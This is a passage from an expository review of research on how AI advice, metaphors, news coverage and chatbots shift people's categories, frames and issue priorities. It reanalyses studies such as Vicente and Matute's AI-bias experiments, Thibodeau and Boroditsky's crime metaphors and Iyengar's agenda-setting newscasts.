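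*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which medical students practised diagnosis with an AI and then worked alone. On 30 cases that depended on a sign nobody had told them about, students who had received only the AI's advice during practice scored 48%. Students who had also been told after each practice case whether they and the AI were right scored 56%. But the right answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so the students given feedback may just have become more inclined to answer "positive", rather than better at recognising the sign. They did worse than the other group on the remaining cases, which fits that explanation.

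### Errors that continue without the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested people after the AI's help had ended. Participants learned to diagnose an invented disease from tissue images by judging whether there were more dark or light cells. A simulated AI diagnosed 50 of 60 images correctly. The other ten had 40% dark cells, but the AI labelled them as though most cells were dark. It was right about images with 30% dark cells, so its boundary lay between 30% and 40% instead of at 50%.

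In the second of three experiments, 100 people labelled the 60 images with the AI's diagnosis in view, and 99 labelled them alone. Everyone then labelled 25 more without help. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, which neither the instructions nor the AI had covered. The table shows the share of the 25 later images that people labelled as mostly dark, calculated from the published error rates.

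| Dark cells in the image | People who had used the AI | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 0% |
| 40% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 58% | 43% |
| 60% | 98% | 97% |
| 70% | 99% | 100% |

The groups differ in the middle of the range and hardly at all at the ends, as expected if a boundary has moved. The midpoint is at about 48% dark cells for people who had used the AI and 51% for the others, so on average the AI users had moved only a small part of the way towards the AI's boundary. Error rates on the images with 40% dark cells varied so much between individuals that this average probably combines a majority who made few such errors with a minority who made many.

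In the third experiment, people mislabelled 37% of the images with 40% dark cells while the AI was advising them and still mislabelled 33% afterwards. Working alone first did not protect another group, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they received the AI's advice. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the unaided images came straight after the assisted ones. They also suggest that some people may have been slow to start looking carefully again. That could explain errors on images with 40% dark cells, but it explains responses to the images with equal numbers less well, because looking carefully would not have revealed an answer.

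### Replications with students and a warning

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Vicente and others that used a similar task with 86 medical students. Students who had used the AI and then worked alone mislabelled 26% of the images on which it had been wrong, compared with 1% for students who had never used it. They labelled 76% of the images with equal numbers in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 39% for the other group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that the original significance tests treated each answer as independent, although each student gave many answers.

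In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three more experiments to test whether a warning would help. In the last one, which had 243 participants, the AI was always wrong about images with 60% dark cells. The table gives the error rates on those images.

| Group | With the AI advising | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, warned that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
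| Warned, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The after-effect appeared again, but its size is harder to establish. The group without the AI (6%) had read the warning, so the fair comparison is with the AI users who had also read it (15%). That difference was not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons in the analysis, and neither was the difference between AI users who had read the warning and those who had not (24%). The second experiment is better evidence that the warning works, since warned participants made fewer of these errors overall. More than 80% of the people who had used the AI in the last experiment said they had detected some of its mistakes, so noticing mistakes again did not guarantee avoiding them.

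Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's errors while the AI is advising them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The suggestions stayed in view, so the experiment did not test whether their influence continued after they were removed.

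### Categories that widen with no one's influence

A boundary can also move without an AI or a partner. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

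In further experiments, the same thing happened when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered money for consistent answers. It also happened with threatening faces and written research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, people rejected ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier.

An AI could set off this process without suggesting a category. If the assistant drafts the manager's handover notes, serious handover failures will become rare, and she may start to call milder delays communication problems.

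Random assignment doesn't remove this explanation, because the cases change as a result of having the assistant. The comparison between managers with and without it therefore adds two things together:

difference in midpoints = effect of the assistant's way of classifying + effect of a different mix of cases

The second term is zero only if every group sees the same mix of cases. Suppose the midpoint falls from 6 days to 4 among managers with the assistant and stays at 6 among managers without it who see the usual cases. A third group has no assistant but sees the same reduced number of handover failures as the first, and its midpoint falls to 5. Comparing the first group with the second suggests that the assistant moved the boundary by two days, but comparing it with the third shows that the assistant moved the boundary by only one. Outside the laboratory, a researcher can't control which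 projects go wrong, but can record the cases each user of the assistant sees and give the same ones to someone in the comparison group.

The face and tissue experiments meet this requirement. Half of the sets of faces were more sad than happy, regardless of the partner, and in the second tissue experiment both groups labelled the same images.

The groups being compared also need equal feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened their category of "blue", as before. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, they narrowed it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are saying "not blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice how often they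 are wrongly saying "blue". If one group of managers hears from clients whether its diagnoses were right and the other doesn't, the two groups' category boundaries could move in opposite directions even if the assistant has no influence.

### Differences from conversation

The logistic curve works for written cases as well as pictures, if the researcher can put them in order. Levari and colleagues ordered research proposals by having people rate how ethical each one was. The size and speed of the effects are less likely to apply to conversation. In the face task, people saw the AI's answer 300 times, each time immediately after giving their own, whereas the manager might read "communication problem" a few times a week, in the middle of a long reply about something else.

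The AI in these tasks also gave no reasons. The manager's assistant can explain why a late handover matters more than a vacancy, and she can object that her team really is too small. Reasons could make a new boundary last longer, because she could work out how it applies to a new case, or they could give her grounds for rejecting it. The face and tissue experiments can't show which is more likely. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which AI dialogues tailored to people's misconceptions about psychology still had an effect two months later. However, that experiment measured stated beliefs, not how people sorted cases.

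The tissue task had a correct boundary, which participants had learned beforehand, so a shift towards the AI's boundary was an error. Nobody can state a correct boundary for how many days of late handovers make a delay a communication problem. A researcher could measure a shift in the manager's midpoint just as precisely, but would need another reason to call it an error.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested less visual categories. In the study, 105 physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had classified as highly or not very sensitive to it. The classification was meaningless, since 70% of patients in each category recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated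 the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first category and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50.

The physicians treated fewer of the supposedly less sensitive patients, so they had fewer chances to discover that the drug worked just as well for them as for the others. A manager who stops advertising vacancies because she now sees a communication problem would likewise learn little about whether hiring would have helped. But the physicians saw the AI's label for every patient, so the experiment did not test whether they would have kept dividing patients this way without it.

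## Crime as a beast or a virus: measuring the effect of a frame

The physicians in the drug experiment saw an explicit label for every patient. An assistant that helps the manager with her delays is more likely to frame them, which means describing them in a way that suggests what kind of problem they are. If it writes that delays are spreading from team to team, she may look for the team where they began, although it never told her to. Researchers in political communication have measured such effects for decades, mostly with news stories.

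In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Beforehand, 28 other people had said how they would deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. They wanted to catch the beast and kill or cage it, but to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore expected "beast" to prompt proposals about police and prisons, and "virus" to prompt proposals about causes such as poverty and poor schools.

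The table shows the share of people who favoured enforcement in this experiment and in four online experiments that followed. The figures for the fifth experiment were calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | Task | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Several metaphorical phrases | Propose a remedy | 74% | 56% |
| 2. One word, in the first sentence | Propose a remedy | 71% | 54% |
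| 3. Word seen before the report, not in it | Propose a remedy | 64% | 65% |
| 4. One word, in the first sentence | Choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 5. One word, in the last sentence | Choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

In the third experiment, people wrote a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Writing the synonym had no effect, though it should have had an effect similar to the metaphor's if the metaphor worked only by making words like "hunt" easier to retrieve. The fifth experiment suggests that the metaphor has to come early, while people are still working out what the report means. In the fourth, people asked for information that fitted the metaphor. This might make a small effect grow, because someone who reads only about the police will probably find more reasons to hire police.

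When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 15 of the 485 students chose the metaphor, and most chose the crime figures. This is weak evidence that the influence was unconscious, because a student could have noticed the metaphor and still thought the figures mattered more.

### Coding open answers

An open-ended question shows which remedies people think of without suggestions from the researcher, but the answers then have to be converted into numbers. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, classified every proposal as enforcement or reform, and split the point between the two categories if the proposal stressed both equally. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.75. Keeping the coders unaware of the condition prevents their expectations from affecting the classifications, although an answer that recommends "treating the infection" would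 reveal which version the student had read.

Identical proposals can also mean different things. In the second experiment, 81 people proposed only more police, which the coders counted as enforcement. But some people think of police officers mainly as a deterrent or as role models for the young, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also asked everyone what a police officer's role in Addison should be. When they used these answers to reclassify the 81 proposals, enforcement fell to 59% among people who had read "beast" and 37% among those who had read "virus", which widened the gap. A researcher who reads that the manager wants "more meetings" would also have to ask what the meetings are for.

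### A follow-up without the effect, and a reply

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that the metaphor also affected people's choices from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers followed up on that version of the task in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), objecting that the earlier studies had no neutral comparison and that the crime report contained other metaphors, such as weakened "defense systems", which could reinforce either reading. They ran one experiment with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. The report called crime a beast, a virus or a "problem", with or without the supporting metaphors. Participants ranked five measures and were scored on how many of their top two were enforcement measures.

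The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, the average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that also questioned people before they read the report, scores rose afterward whatever the metaphor, from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Part of this rise may come from a difference in the questions, because the one before the report asked about the country's top ten cities and the one after it asked about a single city where crime was rising fast.

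Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five measures differently. In 2011, people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), so both teams counted them as enforcement. In 2014, a new sample rated them at 37. With the old coding, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found no significant effect of the metaphor in the largest follow-up experiment or in their own new experiment with 526 people. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform and pooled the two experiments, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

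They report this effect as significant, but a plain comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.16. The significant result comes from a statistical model that lets the effect differ between men and women, and the figure they cite is the estimate for women. The model's estimate for men is almost exactly zero.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran an experiment without the ambiguous measure. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read "beast" and 53.4% of those who read "virus". The published p-value of 0.039 comes from testing whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. But most people preferred patrols and more of them had read "beast", so more than half of the choices would be expected to match even if the metaphor had no effect. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value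 of about 0.08.

Steen and colleagues had people choose from a list and did not repeat the open question, so the original result with open answers still stands. When people choose from a list, the effect of one word is small at best. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the metaphor's effect as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In 2015 they put it at 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with a gap of 10 to 20 points between Republicans and everyone else.

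They also argue that "problem" is not neutral, since people rated it as describing much less severe crime than "beast" or "virus". This makes it harder to tell which metaphor influenced people, but it doesn't explain why "beast" and "virus" readers gave such similar answers in the follow-up.

### How large framing effects are

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with a total of 34,783 participants. It excluded the 2011 crime experiments because they had no version without a metaphor. Metaphorical frames had an average effect of d = 0.11 compared with non-metaphorical ones. The effect was 0.04 for frames that consisted of metaphorical words and 0.22 for frames built on a metaphorical idea, such as covering an election as a contest and reporting who is ahead. Frames built on an idea usually change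 more of the text than one word does, and may give readers different information as well as a different description.

The effect also depended on what researchers asked. For metaphorical words, the average effect was 0.27 on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, but only 0.03 on attitudes, such as support for a policy. Questions about blame are closer than questions about policy support to asking what kind of problem something is, so this is some evidence that opinion questions miss part of a frame's effect. However, the estimate for beliefs comes from 16 experiments, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.48. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers don't publish small studies that find no effect.

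*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) covered 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Researchers therefore can't assume that a change in how the manager describes a delay will change whom she hires. They would have to record what she does.

### Listing thoughts

Researchers can use thought-listing to see what a text has made people think about, whatever their opinion. Participants read something and write down the thoughts and feelings they had while reading, and coders then classify each one. In a 1997 paper, Vincent Price, David Tewksbury and Elizabeth Powers reported two studies in which 278 students read an invented story about possible cuts in state funding for their university. The information was the same for everyone, but the opening and closing paragraphs stressed one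 person's experience, a conflict, or the consequences for the students themselves. A comparison group read only the shared part. The frame affected what the students' thoughts were about and whether they were favourable, but not how many they listed.

Shen, a communication researcher, describes their conclusion as a "hydraulic pattern", in which the thoughts prompted by one frame drive out others. If the manager lists five thoughts about a late project, four of them about handovers, she has less room to think about vacancies. She may still believe that the team is too small, and would say so if asked.

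A list written straight after reading partly repeats the text, so a test of carry-over would use a new text a week later. Coding thousands of lists by hand is slow. In *Frames in thought and Schema development*, Johansson (2025) instead used language-processing software to analyse open answers from two experiments that followed people over time, one about schools and one about antimicrobial resistance, a less familiar issue. He found framing effects in the answers and suggests that people fit new considerations into their existing frames. If so, the manager's "staffing problem" could gradually come to include handovers.

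### Rating how much each consideration matters

In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) measured how important people considered an idea separately from how easily it came to mind, since an idea can come to mind easily and still matter little to them. Participants watched one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Viewers of the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. The two groups also differed in how important they considered public order, and this difference helped to explain the difference in tolerance. The story did not affect how easily the ideas of free speech and public order came to mind.

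A simple model shows how a frame can change the weight of a belief without changing the belief itself. Suppose a viewer's support for allowing the rally is:

support = (weight of free speech × benefit to free speech) − (weight of order × threat to order)

In this invented example, a viewer would rate the benefit at 8 out of 10 and the threat at 7 whichever story she saw.

| | After the free speech story | After the public order story |
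|---|---|---|
| Benefit to free speech | 8 | 8 |
| Threat to order | 7 | 7 |
| Weight of free speech | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight of order | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Support | 4.8 − 2.8 = 2.0 | 3.2 − 4.2 = −1.0 |

She would allow the rally after the first story and ban it after the second, although she expects the same amount of trouble both times. If she rated the threat at 2 instead of 7, her support would be 4.0 after the first story and 2.0 after the second. She would then allow the rally after either story, so her answer to a yes-or-no question would not show the change in weights.

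A researcher applying this to the manager would ask how short-staffed her team is, how late its handovers are, and how much each matters. If the assistant has changed only the weights, only the answers to the last question should change. But people may also rate a consideration as important to justify an opinion they already hold. Nelson and colleagues assigned the stories to viewers but could not assign the weights, so the evidence that the weights caused the opinions is weaker than the evidence that the stories did.

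### Competing frames and time

Most framing experiments show people one frame and question them at once. In experiments reported in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested more realistic conditions by having some people read frames for both sides of an issue, either urban growth or an extremist group's right to rally. A frame's influence depended more on how convincing it was than on how often people encountered it. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in experiments with competing frames.

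In a second set of experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first message kept the opinion they had formed. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2011) tested people immediately after they read a framed news story, or a day, a week or two weeks later, and found the effects surprisingly persistent. How long a frame's effect lasts therefore seems to depend on what people hear afterwards and how much thought they gave the frame at the time.

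Both findings matter for someone who uses an assistant every day. Even if a frame fades within weeks, a manager who sees it every morning has little time to forget it, and the last message she read will often be the assistant's. She may also think harder about a frame when she has to reply to it than when she reads it in a newspaper. But a colleague who keeps pointing at the empty desks gives her a competing frame, which a laboratory experiment with one chatbot leaves out. A study of carry-over should therefore record what else participants read and whom they talk to about the same problem.

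### A chatbot and the defence budget

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* tested framing in conversations with chatbots. 336 Americans rated how much the United States should spend on defence, from 1 (substantially less) to 8 (substantially more). They then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and rated it again. One chatbot argued for lower spending, one argued for higher, and one stayed neutral. The group sizes in the table are sums of the published political subgroups, and d was calculated from the averages and standard deviations.

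| Chatbot | People | Average change | Standard deviation | d against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For lower spending | 99 | −0.44 | 1.14 | −0.17 |
| Neutral | 122 | −0.25 | 1.14 | – |
| For higher spending | 115 | +0.18 | 1.10 | 0.39 |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one that argued for higher spending had a clear effect (p = 0.009), but the one that argued for lower spending did not (p = 0.41), although the paper's summary describes both effects as significant. Ratings fell significantly among people who used the chatbot that argued for lower spending, but they also fell by more than half as much among people who used the neutral one.

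The paper presents these results as effects of value-framing alone, but both partisan chatbots had instructions to "persuasively convince the user" and to appeal to the same value, fiscal conservatism. The chatbots therefore differed mainly in which conclusion they argued for, so the experiment measures persuasion at least as much as framing. Isolating the effect of the frame would require two chatbots that describe the budget differently without recommending anything.

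The study also reports a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position a chatbot argues for. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for lower spending, 12 raised their rating. But so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot, and chance could easily produce a difference of three people. The paper reports that 32 of 62 liberals backfired against the chatbot that argued for higher spending, but its table shows that those 32 kept the same rating. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) lowered it, compared with 9 of 68 (13%) after the neutral chatbot. The study could have missed some backfire because some liberals had already chosen the lowest rating. Still, the ratings are better evidence that the chatbots left many people's views unchanged than that they pushed people in the opposite direction.

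The outcome is a preference about a budget, so it doesn't show what kind of thing people thought defence spending was. One conservative first wrote that the defence budget was "pretty much where it needs to be", but wanted more money for military AI and technology after talking to the pro-spending chatbot. This person may now see defence as a kind of technology policy, or may have accepted one new reason for spending and otherwise think of defence as before.

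Participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment. The chatbots had no significant effect on any of these ratings, even the one for national security, which many people would group with defence. Perhaps participants learned an argument about one budget line rather than a new way of thinking about security, although any effect on the other ratings may have been too small to detect.

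The written reasons are more informative than the ratings, but the published analysis does not isolate the chatbots' effect on them. The count of 71 liberals who reframed their reasons combines all three chatbots, so readers can't tell whether reframing was more common after a partisan chatbot than after the neutral one. Everyone also wrote their second answer right after the conversation.

A sorting task after a delay would be a more direct test. Participants could group 20 budget items, such as veterans' hospitals, border patrols, flood relief by the army and research on computer chips, by type of spending. If people who had talked to the chatbot that argued for higher spending put chip research under defence more often than people who had talked to the neutral one, the chatbot's arguments about technology would have widened their category of defence. Someone with this wider category might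 give the same rating on the eight-point scale as before but mean a larger budget by it.

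## Television news and voice assistants: measuring which issues seem important

The manager's assistant could influence her through the topics it raises, however it describes the delays. If it keeps asking about handovers and never mentions vacancies, she may come to think handovers matter more, even if her beliefs about both stay the same. Communication researchers use the term agenda-setting for the corresponding effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about those issues.

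Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the first empirical study of agenda-setting in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. They compared the answers with how much attention newspapers, television news and news magazines had given each issue. In a later overview, McCombs writes that the answers closely reflected the previous month's coverage, and that more than 300 studies have since documented this influence of news coverage.

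McCombs and Shaw compared one list of issues for all the media with one for all the voters. A match between the lists can't show that the news changed anyone's priorities. Suppose 50% of coverage is about a war, 30% about crime and 20% about taxes, and 50, 30 and 20 of the 100 voters name those issues. The lists match perfectly, but the 50 voters who name the war may have relatives in the army and never watch the news. Editors may also cover whatever already worries their audience.

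### Edited newscasts

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested for such a change in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* by editing newscasts. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch television news at Yale University on four consecutive days. Participants believed they were seeing the previous evening's newscast, but the researchers had inserted older stories about one national problem and removed others. Participants answered questions about eight problems the day before the first newscast and again 24 hours after the last.

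In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence over the four days, and 15 saw none. In the second, three groups of 14 or 15 people each saw between 15 and 21 minutes of stories about one issue (defence, pollution or inflation) and none about the other two.

For each problem, participants rated how important it was, how much they cared about it, how much they talked about it, and how far they agreed that the government should do more about it even if taxes rose. The four answers add up to a score between 4 and 20. Iyengar and colleagues used each person's first score to predict the second, then recorded how far the second score was above or below the prediction. For example, someone who starts at 12, is predicted to end at 13, and ends at 15 has an adjusted change of +2. The table shows the average adjusted changes.

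| Problem | Viewers who saw stories about it | Other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | +0.90 | −0.79 |
| Defence, second experiment | +0.76 | −0.34 and −0.44 |
| Pollution, second experiment | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 |
| Inflation, second experiment | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 |

Among people who saw the defence stories, defence rose from sixth to second of the eight problems in the first experiment and from sixth to fourth in the second. Pollution rose from fifth to second among people who saw stories about it. The inflation stories had no detectable effect, probably because participants had already scored inflation at 18.5 out of 20. A manager who gives handovers the top rating before she gets the assistant could not show an increase either.

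The evidence is less precise than 72 participants might suggest. The researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to a condition, and people in the same session sometimes chatted, so they may have influenced each other. The score also mixes importance with stated opinion, because someone who only becomes more willing to pay taxes for defence scores higher. But the defence result appeared twice, and the researchers report strong support from two later experiments.

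People who remembered more of the inserted stories did not raise their importance ratings more. Those who reported more objections to the stories raised their ratings less (a correlation of −0.40), and people who knew more about politics objected more. Asking the manager how much she remembers of her assistant's messages would therefore be a poor way to estimate the assistant's influence. Asking what objections she had might be more useful, but Iyengar and colleagues did not assign people to object, so something else about the objectors could explain why their ratings rose less.

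The delayed questionnaire shows that the effect lasted at least a day. But participants had agreed not to watch network news at home that week, so competing coverage had little chance to weaken it. The effect also does not mean that viewers were mistaken, since someone who learns of a real weakness in the army has good reason to worry more about defence.

### Judging a president by the issues in the news

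A change in which issues seem important can also change how people judge their leaders. Suppose a viewer thinks President Carter did badly on defence and well on pollution. After a week of defence stories, she might give him a lower overall rating without changing her mind about his record on either issue. Political scientists call this priming, a term psychologists also use for making a word easier to retrieve.

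To test for priming, Iyengar and colleagues calculated how closely people's ratings of Carter on one problem matched their ratings of his overall performance. The table shows the correlations, adjusted for party identification.

| Problem | Viewers who saw stories about it | Other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence, second experiment | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution, second experiment | 0.63 | 0.42 |
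| Inflation, second experiment | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four correlations were higher among people who saw the stories, but the groups were small. Even if every viewer is treated as independent, only the defence difference in the second experiment is unlikely to have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.03, calculated from the published figures). The results for Carter's competence were less consistent. In the first experiment, the correlation with defence was 0.03 among people who saw the defence stories and 0.58 among the others, the opposite of what priming predicts.

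The correlation may also be higher because, after several stories about a weak army, viewers who disliked Carter lowered their rating of his defence record to match their opinion of him. A researcher studying the manager could rule this out by writing descriptions of 30 team leaders whose records on hiring and handovers vary independently, and asking her how good each leader is. She couldn't change the records to fit her verdicts, and 30 verdicts would be enough to estimate roughly how heavily she weighs hiring and handovers.

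### A field experiment with 48 news outlets

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, tested the influence of news outside the laboratory. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets prepared articles on the same subject within a policy area such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose the week in which the outlets would publish.

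In the weeks with the articles, Americans wrote an average of 13,166 additional Twitter posts about the policy area, an increase of 10.4% relative to the whole week's posts. King and colleagues report an increase of 62.7% because they compare the whole week's additional posts with the total for one average day. The increase was largest on the first day and had fallen to about zero by the sixth.

The outlets published as usual and readers didn't know about the experiment, so it is better evidence about ordinary news reading than the sessions at Yale. But it measured what people posted about rather than which issues they thought were important. People can post about water while caring more about jobs, or worry about water without ever posting. Posting declined within a week, but people's concern may have lasted longer or ended sooner.

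A company could test an assistant in a similar way. It would randomly choose the weeks in which the assistant asks about handovers first, then count how often managers raise handovers in meetings where the assistant isn't used. This design works well for effects that fade quickly. But if managers learned a lasting category one week, they would still use it the next, and comparing the weeks would underestimate the effect.

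### The "most important problem" question

Surveys usually measure the public's priorities with a question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is easy to ask and doesn't suggest any answers, but it measures several things at once.

Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that asking people for the "most important problem" confuses the importance of an issue with how much of a problem it currently is. In his model, an issue's score is the product of the two, and people name the issue with the highest score. A manager asked for the most important problem in her team might therefore give a different answer after hiring an engineer, even if staffing is as important to her as before.

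| Problem | Importance | How bad it is | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing, before | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Staffing, after | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Communication, both times | 0.4 | 8 | 3.2 |

Her answer changes from staffing to communication, although communication is no worse and matters no more to her than before. When a question allows only one answer or requires a ranking, one problem can rise only if another falls. Wlezien found that in Gallup polls from 1973 to 2000, more people named the economy when economic indicators worsened, so the answers partly followed events. Replacing "problem" with "issue" does little to help. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two versions produced very similar answers.

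Other wording changes matter a great deal. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 906 Americans to one of four versions of the question in September 2009. The first three versions asked for the most important problem, and the fourth asked for the most serious one.

| Problem facing… | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
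|---|---|---|
| the country today | 49% | 1% |
| the world today | 32% | 7% |
| the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| the world in the future, if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Depending on the version, a newspaper could report that hardly anyone gave priority to the environment or that it was the leading concern. Changes in how people give their answers can also affect comparisons over time. In June 2025, YouGov's survey series *Most important issues facing the US* began showing respondents the whole list of issues at once. Before that, respondents rated each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally important.

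People may also name an issue because they have just heard about it, believe the news is full of it, or are personally affected by it. In *The EU on the agenda?*, a study of Norway's 2025 election, Graneng and Goldberg address part of this difficulty by distinguishing the preferred, perceived and actual salience of the country's relations with the European Union. A manager could similarly say which problem deserves more attention and, separately, which one her assistant mentions most. If only her second answer changes, she has noticed what the assistant emphasizes but has not adopted its priorities.

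People may also call an issue important without it affecting their decisions. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) examined American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 that asked people how important various issues were to them. When judging candidates, people did not give more weight to the issues they called important. The 30 fictional team leaders would therefore be a useful check on what the manager says about her own priorities.

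The answer can also change because a category has widened. Someone who comes to see high rents as a result of immigration may name "immigration" instead of "housing", even though rents worry her as much as before. A coder would record that immigration had become more important to her. Asking her for an example of the problem would show that she still means rent.

### Dutch users of a voice assistant

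In *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Resendez, Araujo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands on seven consecutive days in October 2021 to compare users of different news sources. For news, 112 mainly used Google Assistant, 126 used Facebook, and 114 used the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Each day, participants listed and ranked the five most important issues facing the country and, separately, the five most important issues in the news.

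Coders classified the answers by topic and by event. For example, they classified "Ajax", a football club, as the topic "sports" and the event "Ajax football game". The researchers then listed each day's five most common answers, once for all participants and once for the users of each channel. An answer counted as agreement if it was on the list. Two questions, two ways of classifying answers and two kinds of list made eight comparisons.

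Resendez and colleagues found that Google Assistant users were less likely to agree than NOS readers or Facebook users in six of the eight comparisons. The two exceptions were the comparisons of events that people considered important for the country. Facebook users did not differ significantly from NOS readers. The researchers had expected NOS readers to agree most and Facebook users least, with Google Assistant users in between, because Facebook personalises its news feed the most. Trust in a channel and attention to its news did not strengthen agreement as they had predicted either.

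Asking separately about the country and the news improved on the usual question. Google Assistant users agreed less on both the topics facing the country and those in the news, so the pattern was not limited to their impressions of news coverage.

But the assistant may not have caused it. Participants had chosen their own news channels, and people who get news from a voice assistant may have had unusual priorities to begin with. They may also have used other sources. The study measured users' agreement with other people, but a test of influence would compare each user's answers with what Google Assistant had told that person. Low agreement among its users could mean that it gave each of them different news and they all adopted its priorities, or that they ignored it and followed their own interests.

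In 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google Assistant also worked differently from today's chatbots. When users asked for news, it mostly played short items from news organisations. A chatbot can write its own account of the news, answer questions about it and suggest what to ask next.

### Chatbots in the 2025 Norwegian election

In a study of Norway's 2025 election campaign, Stefan Geiß (2026, *Communication and Change*) compared what chatbots emphasised with what search results and news websites did. With ordinary questions, the chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the other sources. But they gave roughly similar attention to all major parties, while the news media concentrated on the large ones. When the questions included personal information, such as the user's job or ideology, the chatbots shifted to issues and parties that fitted the question.

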